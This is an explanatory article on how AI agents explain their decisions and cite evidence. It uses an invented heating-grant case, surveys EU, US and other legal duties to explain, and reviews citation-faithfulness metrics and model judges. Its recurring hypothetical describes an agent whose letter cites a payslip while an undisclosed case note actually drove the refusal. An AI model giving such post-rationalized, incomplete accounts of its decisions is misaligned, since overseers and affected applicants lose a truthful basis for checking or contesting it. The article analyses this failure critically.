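# AI agents that explain their decisions and cite evidence: what is required, what the explanations show, and how agents are trained to give them

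## What a deployed agent does and what an explanation of it can mean

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over several steps, calling tools and acting on what they return. A program that reads an application, looks up the rules, queries a register and sends out a decision letter is an agent, but a chatbot that answers one question and stops is not. In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) list early uses in customer-service centres and in checking the risk models of financial firms, along with search-and-rescue drones that so far fly only in simulation. They use "agentic system" only for several agents working together, but the difficulties of explanation arise even with a single agent.

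People wanted explanations from autonomous machines before language models ran them. In *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017) call a system's ability to explain its decisions and the reasoning behind them "explainable agency". In their examples, a passenger wants to know a self-driving car's "reasons" for an unfamiliar turn, while a commander whose robot has dropped a high-priority goal may request "justification". The word "explanation" covers both requests, though they are different. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Lazar (2022) defines explaining as communicating information that lets some audience reach a justified understanding of a thing, not merely a feeling of having understood it. How much information is enough depends on what the audience is trying to do. For example, someone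 who wants to build the same Lego castle needs to know how the builder put it together.

### How an agent reaches a decision

We use one invented case throughout. A city pays a heating grant to low-income households, and an agent handles the applications. Rule 4.2 of the scheme requires a monthly household income under 2,400 euros. One applicant's payslip shows 2,610 euros. Her file also holds an old case note in which a caseworker recommended refusal. The agent refuses the grant, and its letter cites Rule 4.2 and the payslip but doesn't mention the note.

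The agent's language model only takes in text and produces more text, repeatedly. Ordinary software around it turns some of that text into actions. The process starts with instructions from the city's staff, which might tell the model to decide each application under the scheme's rules and to cite documents. Rule 4.2 is a requirement, meaning a rule from outside the model (a law, a company policy, a procedure) that a decision must satisfy.

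Training does not reliably teach a model a municipal rule, and this applicant's payslip was not in the training data. The software therefore uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches documents and adds them to the model's input before it answers. Here the search returns the rule, the payslip and the case note, so the note becomes part of the input in the same way as the payslip.

Next the model writes out some reasoning, called its chain of thought, before it answers. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports that prompting for such steps often improves performance on complex tasks. It also describes ReAct, a method that alternates reasoning with actions. An action is usually a tool call, in which the model writes a request in a fixed format, such as a request for the applicant's entry in the population register. The software runs the request and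 adds the result to the text that the model sees at the next step. This repeats until the model enters a refusal in the city's system and writes the letter.

The letter, like the chain of thought, is generated text. Together they make up the agent's stated reasoning, meaning the reasons it writes down before or after deciding. When the model writes the letter, its input includes the rule, the payslip, the note and its own earlier text, but nothing in the loop forces it to mention whatever made the difference to the decision. The software may also keep a trace, the stored record of what the agent received, wrote, called and did.

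### Four things people call an explanation

The letter offers a *justification*, an account of why the decision is right. Philosophers would say that it gives normative reasons, which are reasons that favour an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes these from motivating reasons, the reasons for which someone actually acts. The letter justifies the decision well, because the applicant earns 210 euros more than the ceiling and the rule makes no exception for her.

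Writers use "justification" in different ways. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), drawing on the legal scholar Malgieri, treats an explanation as one part of a justification, so justifying a decision would include saying which factors led to it. Lazar defines a "mere justification" as one that accounts only for why an act was permissible or impermissible. A survey passage quoted in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) says that a justification may or may not describe how the decision came about. Lazar's narrower sense is the useful one for the heating grant, because a letter can fully justify the refusal without saying what caused it.

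A *causal account* identifies the basis of the decision, meaning the inputs and internal processing that made the agent decide as it did, whether or not the agent mentions them. The Stanford entry gives a human parallel in which a corrupt Chancellor introduces a sugar tax. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it, but she introduces it because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company.

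The agent could be in the same position. Three agents with different dispositions would all send this applicant the same letter, and their behavior would differ only if someone changed the file and ran the case again. The table shows what each would do if the income were 2,310 euros, which qualifies, or if the note were missing.

| What moves the agent | Note in file, income 2,610 (the actual case) | No note, income 2,610 | Note in file, income 2,310 | No note, income 2,310 |
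|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income only | refuses | refuses | grants | grants |
| Note only | refuses | grants | refuses | grants |
| Either one is enough | refuses | refuses | refuses | grants |

If the agent responds only to the note, its refusal is correct and the note caused it. Ablation means removing a piece of input and re-running the model to see what changes. For the agent in the bottom row, ablating the note alone would not change the refusal, so an investigator might conclude that the note had no effect. Yet the same agent would refuse a qualifying household because of an old note.

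Philosophers face the same difficulty with beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* uses the term "basing relation" for the relation between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it. Philosophers disagree about whether to analyse this relation through actual causes or through what would have happened otherwise. For an agent, the claim that "the note caused it" should therefore specify whether the note caused the decision alone, contributed to it, or would have been enough without the payslip.

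The distinction matters for citations too. The letter has citation support because Rule 4.2 and the payslip both back the refusal. Citation faithfulness also requires that the cited source helped cause the model to make the claim. If only the note caused the agent to refuse, its citations are not faithful, and the letter is a case of post-rationalization, which means reaching an answer first and then attaching a source that appears to fit it.

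The letter would still be plausible, in that it convinces a reader, but that does not make it faithful. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) makes a related argument about language models that account for *human* choices. It argues that neither correctly predicting a person's choice nor attaching a persuasive story to it establishes why the person made it. The argument also applies to an agent's account of its own decisions, but an investigator can remove a page from the file and run the agent again, whereas a human caseworker cannot go back and decide the same case without that page. If the agent's output varies from run to run, a single rerun may not settle much.

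A *record* lists what happened, in order. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) builds one by breaking the user's goal into conditions that can be checked separately. For each condition at each step, the method marks whether the agent's next action treats the condition as settled, whether the agent's visible text supports that, and whether anything returned from outside the agent supports it. These three yes-or-no marks give eight combinations. Four are mismatches, such as when an agent proceeds as if it had established something it never looked up. The method does not judge whether the final answer is correct.

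For the heating grant, such a record would probably show no problems. The agent had to establish the household's income, a document returned from outside shows it, and the agent acted accordingly. The old note would appear among the retrieved documents, though the letter to the applicant doesn't mention it. But all three agents in the table could leave the same record, so the record alone cannot show which of them decided her case.

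A *description of the model's internals* would identify the components that carried the income figure, or the word "refusal" from the note, through to the output. Researchers call this work mechanistic interpretability. Chaduvula and colleagues describe it as reverse-engineering a model's computations to find the circuits behind a behaviour, and note that it still focuses on a single inference step. It can form part of a causal account, but a list of active components explains little to someone who wants to know whether the case note mattered until a researcher connects those components to the note and to the refusal.

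### Which explanation serves which purpose

An applicant who wants to *contest* the refusal needs the justification first, since it gives her a rule and a figure to dispute. She might point out, for example, that the payslip includes a one-off bonus. But if the note is enough to produce a refusal, she could correct the income and be refused again, and she can hardly argue against a note she has never heard of. So contesting a refusal sometimes requires the causal account as well. There are separate legal requirements for what the city must tell her.

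*Checking* a decision can mean asking whether it was right or whether the agent reached it properly. To check whether the refusal was right, an official needs the justification and the documents behind it, and for Rule 4.2 only has to compare two numbers. Checking how the agent reached it requires the record and the causal account. Lazar argues that this second check matters even when the outcome is correct, because people deserve protection from "accidentally justified" decisions as well as from wrong ones. He cites Australia's Robodebt scheme, an automated system that sent thousands of debt notices to people it had classed as overpaid. An explanation of its decisions revealed that it averaged incomes under a rule it should not have applied.

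A long-standing objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation, because most patients would take a treatment that works over one that doctors can explain. Lazar replies that medicine has trials to verify the treatment and doctors whose interests broadly match the patient's, while public decisions often have neither. When a court detains a defendant because a system predicts rearrest, nobody can observe what he would have done if released. The heating grant decision is easier to check. When the rule is clear and the payslip is undisputed, we can largely judge the decision by its outcome, and the causal question matters mainly for the next case.

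Lazar also holds that citizens do not need to know how a model works technically to judge whether officials are exercising power properly. They need to know which rules applied, what evidence the decision used, whether like cases were decided alike and who had the authority to decide. Lazar seems right about the technical workings, but the causal question remains because the letter leaves uncertain what evidence the decision used.

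To *repair* the system, engineers need the causal account to know what to fix and the record to find where the fault entered. If old notes are swaying refusals, the city might drop them from the search. Zhu and colleagues identify this kind of fault as currently hard to see, because existing tools do not show which stored memories an agent retrieved or ignored, or how outdated ones shape its reasoning. A description of the internals becomes useful if the trouble lies in the model itself, such as a general tendency to defer to any earlier recommendation. Even then, retraining might remove the tendency without anyone locating it in the model.

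*Predicting* the agent's next decision requires no explanation as long as new cases resemble old ones. Wang points out that a good fit to past behaviour supports prediction without identifying a mechanism. If every applicant with an old note has so far earned too much, and every applicant without one has earned little enough to qualify, all three agents in the table have identical histories. An observer will predict each of them perfectly until an applicant breaks the pattern, for example by having a note and an income of 2,310 euros. For that case the observer needs a causal account of how the decision changes with the file. The justification in the letter would mislead anyone who believed it into expecting a grant.

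### From one prediction to a sequence of actions

Most of the tools that researchers had for explaining a model's output before agents arrived apply to what Chaduvula and colleagues call the static setting, in which a system maps an input *x* to an output *y* = *f*(*x*) and the explanation concerns that one mapping. Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, score the input's features. LIME fits a simple model that approximates the complicated one near a single prediction. For each feature, SHAP averages how much the output changes when that feature is added to each possible combination of the others. A set of *n* features has 2ⁿ possible combinations.

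An agent produces a trajectory, (*s*₀, *a*₀, *o*₀, *s*₁, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *s*_T), where *s* is the agent's state at a step, *a* is the action it takes and *o* is the observation it gets back. Zhu and colleagues argue that SHAP's calculation fails for the components of such a system because they depend on one another. For example, handling a grant application might take four stages, each of which needs the one before it: fetch the file, read off the income, compare it with the rule and write the letter. Only five of the sixteen combinations of stages can run (none, the first, the first two, the first three and all four), so scores averaged over the other eleven would be meaningless.

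That objection applies less to documents than to stages. An agent still runs without the case note, so it makes sense to score the documents in front of it at a given step. But a score for one step may miss a document's influence on earlier steps. In a variant of the example, reading the note might lead the agent to skip a query about deductible housing costs. When it later compares income with the ceiling, the figure of 2,610 determines the result, and a feature score for that step would credit only the payslip, even though the note had changed what the agent looked up. Zhu and colleagues describe errors of this sort, which arise at one step and surface as failures several steps later. Chaduvula and colleagues therefore ask why the agent took *this* action *now*, given the alternatives open to it and what it had seen so far. They think scores for single steps can help answer that if they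 come with those alternatives and some way of connecting the steps.

They also compared a static task with agent tasks. The static task was sorting job advertisements into IT and non-IT. Feature rankings for a simple word-based classifier stayed fairly stable under small changes to the input, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 means identical rankings), compared with 0.61 for a small neural network. The agent tasks were 50 airline customer-service tasks attempted by OpenAI's o4-mini (April 2025). A second language model scored each trace against a rubric of separately checkable criteria, without knowing whether the run had succeeded. It flagged the agent for losing track of the state of the task in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Runs with that flag succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without it.

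These results are suggestive but rest on small numbers. The paper reports 28 successes in one place, while its percentages imply 31, and it describes its conclusions as mainly correlational. The experiment also did not really compare the two approaches, because Chaduvula and colleagues applied SHAP to a separate statistical model that predicted success from the rubric flags, not to the agent's own choices. This design is why SHAP could not locate the fault in a particular run. The case against carrying feature scores over unchanged therefore rests mostly on the argument about sequences, which is a good one, and only a little on the data.

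They propose delivering an explanation as a bundle of the account itself, the evidence and context it refers to, and some check on its reliability. For the heating grant, the bundle would contain the letter, the trace showing the case note among the retrieved documents, and the results of rerunning the application with the note removed and with the income changed.

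## What laws and regulators require an explanation to contain

Laws differ on what the city owes the applicant whose heating grant it refused. Some require an organisation to state what actually caused a decision. Others require a log, or enough material for a professional to judge the matter herself. Lawmakers often used the word "explanation" without defining it, so these differences appear only in the detailed wording.

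### European data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. A city that lets an agent refuse grants would probably rely on an authorising law. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person affected to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

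The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that those words give people a right to have an individual decision explained. Lawyers had argued over this for years because the phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble.

In that case a mobile phone operator refused a customer, whom the Court calls CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had assessed her, the company gave her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information suggested that her credit standing was very good, despite the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had breached Article 15(1)(h). The company supplied nothing more, and the Vienna city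 authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that it had already done enough.

CK then went to Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert to determine what information she needed. The expert listed her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. To let her verify this information, the company would also have to provide a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether information is "meaningful" only if the recipient can determine that the decision was actually based on it. This is nearly the same as asking whether the agent based its decision on the payslip or the case note.

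The Court of Justice held that the controller (the organisation responsible for the processing) must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied". CK had to be able to understand which of her personal data the company used, however complex the system was. If the "actual" profiling differed from the result the company had sent her, the company had to explain the difference, so an accurate description of some other calculation would not be enough.

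The Court ruled that a controller cannot meet the duty to explain by handing over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The city therefore could not comply by sending the applicant its agent's entire trace. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far a change in her data would have changed the result. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court said the duty covers which data the controller used and how.

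In the heating grant example, if the old case note caused the refusal, a letter that cites only the payslip does not describe the procedure actually applied, and it omits personal data that the agent used. The city might follow the Court's suggestion about varying the data and write that an income under 2,400 euros would have led to a grant. That statement is true only if the agent responds to income alone. The applicant can request a copy of the note under Article 15(3), but the copy wouldn't show her that the note affected the decision.

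The judgment requires the explanation to be true but does less to help the applicant verify it. The Court answered the Vienna court's question about checking together with its other questions and did not give CK a separate right to test the explanation, so an applicant may need a regulator or a judge to check it. A company that pleads trade secrets must show the allegedly protected information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally excluded access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

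All of this applies only if the decision is based solely on automated processing. If a caseworker signs the refusals, the city might argue that Article 22 no longer applies. The Court's earlier SCHUFA judgment of 2023 makes that harder to argue. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* summarises the judgment as holding that producing a credit score is already an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding about a contract. The judgment concerned a score that one company supplied to another, so applying it to an agent inside a city office would extend it, though this would be a natural extension if the caseworker approves whatever the agent drafts.

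### The AI Act, and which parts apply now

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for AI systems according to their risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including assessing creditworthiness and deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits. The heating-grant agent very likely falls under Annex III. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. The city is the deployer of the heating-grant agent.

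Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be technically capable of logging events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks, monitoring the system after it reaches the market, and overseeing its operation. A log that lists the rule, the payslip and the note could meet this standard regardless of which one led to the agent's decision, and the letter's citation of the payslip doesn't affect whether it does.

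Articles 13 and 14 concern the people who work with the system. Article 13 requires enough transparency for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe, "where applicable", what the system can do to help explain its output, which gives providers considerable discretion. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, which includes detecting anomalies, interpreting its output correctly and overriding it. A caseworker who has the payslip can check the result, but she cannot tell that the system habitually defers to old notes if its letter never mentions that habit. The duty is therefore mostly to supply material that a person can check, and whether that material must include the causes of the output depends on what kind of anomaly the overseer is supposed to find.

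Only Article 86 gives the applicant herself a right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from most Annex III systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

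"Main elements" could mean the legal grounds for the decision, in which case citing Rule 4.2 and the payslip would be enough, or it could mean whatever determined the outcome, in which case the letter should include the note. The duty to describe the system's role favours the wider reading, since it is hard to describe the agent's role honestly without saying that it followed an old recommendation. But Article 86 lacks the word "actually", which was central to CK's case. It also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, published an argument that Article 86 may therefore have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR. It is probably most useful for decisions in which a person plays a real part, because Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover those.

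In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 12, 13 and 14. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The preamble gives late technical standards and late appointments of national authorities as the reasons. It also confirms a grace period for types of high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date, which lasts as long as their design stays the same. However, the 2024 Act gave systems for public authorities a final deadline of 2 August 2030.

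Going by the wording of the amended provision on dates, Article 86 already applies. It belongs to Chapter IX, which the postponement does not affect. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended provision, keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and does not list Article 86 among the exceptions. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the same date for all remaining provisions that the Omnibus did not postpone. Before the amendment, a consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) also gave that date for Article 86.

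However, the right depends on a "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. A city could argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk before December 2027. The applicant could reply that Annex III already lists the system, and that legislators who wanted to delay Article 86 could have named it, as they named other provisions. Her reading fits the text better, but the city's has some practical support. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Commission has published only draft guidelines on classification and has until August 2027 to issue final ones. An applicant would be wise to rely on the GDPR as well.

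### American credit law

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender who refuses credit to give the applicant specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them (12 CFR 1002.9). Saying that she failed to meet internal standards or reach a qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender with a scoring system must disclose every factor that was a principal reason, even one that will puzzle the applicant, such as the commentary's example of the age of a car.

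This requires the lender to name the factors that actually caused the decision, but not to describe how or why each one counted against the applicant. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help her. It also lets lenders choose how to select the reasons. For example, they can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants.

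The two methods can rank the reasons differently. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for income and 12 for length of employment. If applicants near the pass mark average 20 for income and 18 for employment, her shortfalls are 10 and 6, so income comes first. If all applicants average 22 and 30, her shortfalls are 12 and 18, so employment comes first. Both lists contain only factors that the lender scored. Neither method determines which change would have reversed the refusal.

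If an American lender used the agent to decide on heating *loans*, a letter naming only income would break the rule whenever the note was also a principal reason. That includes the agent for which either one is enough, because the letter would omit one of the two reasons. The commentary also fits agents awkwardly because it distinguishes scoring systems from the judgement of a person who reviews an application. A language model that reads a file has no table of points and isn't a person, so a lender would first have to establish which factors the model used.

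In Circular 2022-03, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, told lenders that using algorithms too complicated or opaque to understand does not excuse them from giving reasons. In Circular 2023-03, it warned them not to tick the closest reason on its sample form if that reason did not reflect the real one. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in one notice in May 2025, so anyone citing either circular should check its status first. Even if they were withdrawn, lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons, because that duty comes from Regulation B and its commentary, while circulars interpret the law for enforcers.

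### Clinical software in the United States

Under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, some software that makes recommendations to clinicians does not count as a medical device, so the rules for devices do not apply to it. Among other conditions, the software must enable the clinician to "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the recommendation. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify for this exemption.

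The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued final guidance on these conditions in September 2022 and revised it in January 2026. The guidance recommends providing material such as the intended patients, the inputs, a plain-language summary of the logic and the supporting data, and any relevant information missing for the particular patient. A clinician can use this material to form her own view, but none of it tests what made the software produce the recommendation.

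The FDA does not regulate grants, but the comparison is useful. A caseworker who has Rule 4.2 and the payslip can reach the refusal without trusting the agent. That serves the statute's purpose even if the agent recommended refusal because of the note. If "the basis" of a recommendation means its real basis, however, concealing the note leaves the caseworker reviewing the wrong thing. This objection is stronger in medicine, where choosing a treatment often involves weighing several considerations. A clinician who sees only the favourable evidence may agree with a recommendation that she would have questioned had she known its real basis.

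### Financial supervisors and a technical standard

Supervisors of financial firms mostly want to know whether a firm controls its systems. In 2026 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together the world's securities regulators, published a *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets*. It is guidance for regulators and gives customers no right to an explanation. According to a summary on Mondaq, its principles include explainability and transparency, and record-keeping is among the areas for supervisors to examine. The summary adds that a firm may be unable to diagnose the root causes of incidents if its systems are hard to interpret, which gives firms a reason to seek explanations that identify what caused a system's behavior.

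The toolkit also grades systems by human involvement. A person may decide whether to use the system's output, approve each action in advance, or only be able to stop an action. In the fourth category, the system acts without human involvement, as the heating agent does. IOSCO considers human oversight useful but notes that overseers may rely too heavily on AI. It also says that retrieval-augmented generation reduces false statements but does not eliminate them.

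Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published its final Guideline E-23 on model risk in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* (Friesen, 2026) noted in July 2026 that banks and insurers had less than a year to prepare. The guideline covers how institutions govern, document, test and monitor their models, including both AI and older statistical ones. Citing a payslip in one refusal letter would not replace that work. If a bank's own testing showed that irrelevant notes were causing refusals, the supervisor would have reason to treat this as a model risk, even if each letter looked sound.

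*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (NIST IR 8312, 2021), a non-binding report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, contains the clearest statement that an explanation should give the true cause of a decision. Under its principle of "explanation accuracy", an explanation should correctly reflect the reason for the output or the system's process. The report distinguishes this from decision accuracy, which is whether the output is right. If the note alone caused the refusal, the heating letter fails the explanation accuracy principle even though the decision is right.

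The table lists these answers. Where a rule does not govern municipal grants, the answer is for an equivalent decision in a field the rule does govern.

| Source | What it mainly demands | Is the payslip enough if the note drove the refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A causal account, in plain terms | No |
| AI Act, Article 12 | A record | The citation has no bearing on it |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Material that staff can interpret and check | Enough to check the result, not to notice the note's influence |
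| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the decision's main elements | Disputed, probably not |
| Regulation B | The true principal reasons | No |
| US clinical software law | Material that a professional can review independently | Arguably yes |
| IOSCO toolkit and Guideline E-23 | Records and evidence of control | No, since they look beyond the single letter |
| NIST IR 8312 | A causal account | No |

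### Does a right to explanation require causal truth?

Legal scholars were already debating this in 2017. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that the GDPR entitled people to be told how a system generally functions, not the reasons for a particular decision. Selbst and Powles replied that year that information is only meaningful if it helps a person exercise their rights. The Court of Justice has since taken a position much closer to that of Selbst and Powles. The remaining question is how literally to read "actually applied".

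Those who doubt that the law requires an explanation to state what actually caused a decision can point to how it treats officials. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court held that a litigant should not have questioned the Secretary of Agriculture about the mental process behind his order. Courts normally examine the stated grounds and the file. If a human caseworker had made up her mind on reading the old note and then written a correct letter about income, hardly anyone would find out, and the refusal would stand. The doubters can argue that an agent should not face a stricter test. They can add that the Court of Justice cited guidelines under which a controller may give the "rationale" or the "criteria" for a decision, and Rule 4.2 is a criterion. They also worry that a strict duty might just reward organisations for sounding certain, because nobody can yet determine the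 complete cause of a language model's answer from its internals.

The Court said, however, that the purpose of the right is to let people contest decisions effectively. An applicant cannot do that if she spends her appeal disputing a payslip that made no difference. Courts also sometimes reject the grounds an official offers. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that the reason was contrived. Courts' reluctance to probe officials' minds protects officials from interrogation and respects the independence of their office. That rationale applies less well to software, which needs neither protection.

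Those who say an explanation must give the real causes of a decision have the better argument, provided they don't ask for too much. Regulation B requires a lender to give the true factors but not to describe how they worked. The Court of Justice requires an explanation of the procedure actually applied and considers the algorithm itself unhelpful. Both require only a true account of which facts in the file made a difference. This removes much of the practical difficulty, since an organisation can change facts in the file and see whether the decision changes, without understanding the model's internals. Neither specifies how much testing is enough, or what to say when either of two factors would have been sufficient on its own.

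### When the organisation that must explain lacks the evidence

All of these duties assume that somebody can find out what happened. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, by Piernot and Ana Jankov, argues that the organisation that owes the explanation often does not hold the evidence for it. An AI-assisted decision may depend on a software supplier, a cloud service, the company that built the underlying model, and the deployer's own settings. Firms often log what they sent to an AI service and what came back, but not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents or the thresholds that shaped the result. Suppliers also update or replace models, so a system may behave differently after the deployer has tested it.

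Similarly, the phone company refused CK, but Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her and knew the method. SCHUFA narrows this gap by treating the creation of an influential score as itself a decision, which puts the duty to explain on the company that holds the method. That duty is harder to assign when several suppliers assemble an agent. In the heating case, the city has the application file, a contractor may control which documents the search returns, and a model company has the model. None of the three could establish alone why the agent refused the grant.

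The AI Act deals with part of this. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Under Article 26(6), deployers must keep the automatic logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". A city whose contractor keeps the logs could comply with Article 26(6) and still have nothing to examine when the applicant complains. Both provisions are in Section 3 of Chapter III, so they don't apply to Annex III systems until December 2027.

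Even good technical logs may miss what the people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that recording inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions isn't enough for high-risk work that people and AI systems share, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. The opening wording of Article 12 doesn't go that far. It refers only to "events". But the gap matters for Article 86. If a caseworker approved the refusal, the city must explain the agent's role, and a log of the agent's actions alone wouldn't show whether she read the file or just clicked "approve".

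Under data protection law, a controller must still explain its decision when evidence is missing. The Court of Justice said that complexity cannot relieve a controller of this obligation, and its solution for trade secrets works only if the controller has something to show the authority or the judge. The city therefore has to secure access to the evidence before it deploys the agent, for example through a contract that requires its suppliers to save the prompt, retrieved documents and model version for each decision, and to keep that version available for reruns. If the model company retires the version before the applicant complains, the city can still prove that her income was too high, but it can no longer rerun her application on that model with the note removed.

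## Whether a cited source supports the claim

Anyone with Rule 4.2 and the payslip can check the heating letter's claim that the applicant's income is over the ceiling. When an agent cites hundreds of web pages in one report, someone has to define what counts as support and then find a way to check that many citations.

### Entailment, citation recall and citation precision

Researchers usually define citation support through *entailment*. A text entails a claim if anyone who accepts the text must also accept the claim. The payslip entails that the applicant earned 2,610 euros, but not that she earned too much, because the ceiling appears only in Rule 4.2. Only the two documents together entail the letter's sentence.

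A source can entail a false claim, since a forged payslip would support the sentence as well as a genuine one. Citation faithfulness also requires that the agent used the documents, which entailment does not show.

Researchers still mostly score whole reports with two measures from the ALCE benchmark, introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023). *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) summarizes *citation recall* as the percentage of sentences that their cited passages entail, and *citation precision* as the percentage of citations that help to support their sentences. ALCE treats a citation as irrelevant if it cannot support the sentence alone and the other citations support the sentence just as well without it. In the heating letter, both citations count because removing either one leaves the sentence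 unsupported. A third citation to the scheme's opening hours would be irrelevant.

Suppose a report has ten sentences that need a citation. Six are fully supported, so recall is 6/10, or 0.6. Those six carry nine citations, all of which help support their sentences. The other four sentences carry three citations between them. Two of these lead to pages on another subject, and one backs only half of its sentence. The fourth sentence has no citation. Nine of the twelve citations contribute support, so precision is 9/12, or 0.75. If a scorer also counted the citation that backs half of its sentence, precision would be 10/12, or 0.83, and recall would not change.

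An agent could score well on precision by citing only its safest sentences. Researchers therefore often combine the two measures into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) gives as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

For the example this is 0.9/1.35, or about 0.67.

### How a model judges support, and where it errs

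Most research teams can't pay people to read thousands of cited pages, so they use a *judge*, a model that reads a claim and the text of its source and decides whether the source supports the claim. ALCE used a model trained to recognise entailment, which agreed with human annotators 85.1% of the time on citation recall and 77.6% on citation precision. The model could not detect partial support, which led to false alarms. When it flagged a citation as irrelevant, human annotators agreed only 66.1% of the time.

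More recent work usually prompts a general language model to act as the judge. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) compared GPT-5.5 with two physicians on 300 cited medical claims and found 91.3% agreement. Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.82. Most disagreements concerned claims that needed one small inference. For example, an agent cites a warning against using a drug when a patient's eGFR, a measure of kidney function, is below 30, and concludes that a patient with an eGFR of 72 needs no change of dose. The physicians accepted 82% of such inferences and the judge accepted 68%. Rejecting the inference in the example is defensible because the warning does not strictly entail anything about the dose at 72, so the disagreement is partly about how much background knowledge a reader may add.

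A model can also agree well with humans on average but judge difficult citations poorly. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) had six models label a set of citations and asked a human to settle the 378 cases where the models disagreed. Individual models matched the human's label on whether the source supported the facts in only 43% to 67% of these cases. Some of that drop is inevitable, since models that disagree cannot all be right. But the ranking also changed, with Claude Opus 4.6 performing best on the full benchmark and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini performing best on the disputed cases.

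Taking a vote among several judges helps less than it seems to, because judges make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studied ten judges whose errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.21. For *n* equally correlated measurements, the effective number of independent measurements is by the standard formula *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation. For these judges that is 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, which matches the paper's estimate. In up to 28% of comparisons between two systems, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored the shared errors.

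*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) adds that each judge applies its own threshold for support, and that averaging them does not reveal the correct one. Like Hossain and colleagues, it recommends checking judges against examples whose correct labels are known. A support score is therefore hard to interpret without some human labels from the same kind of material.

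### How often citations hold up

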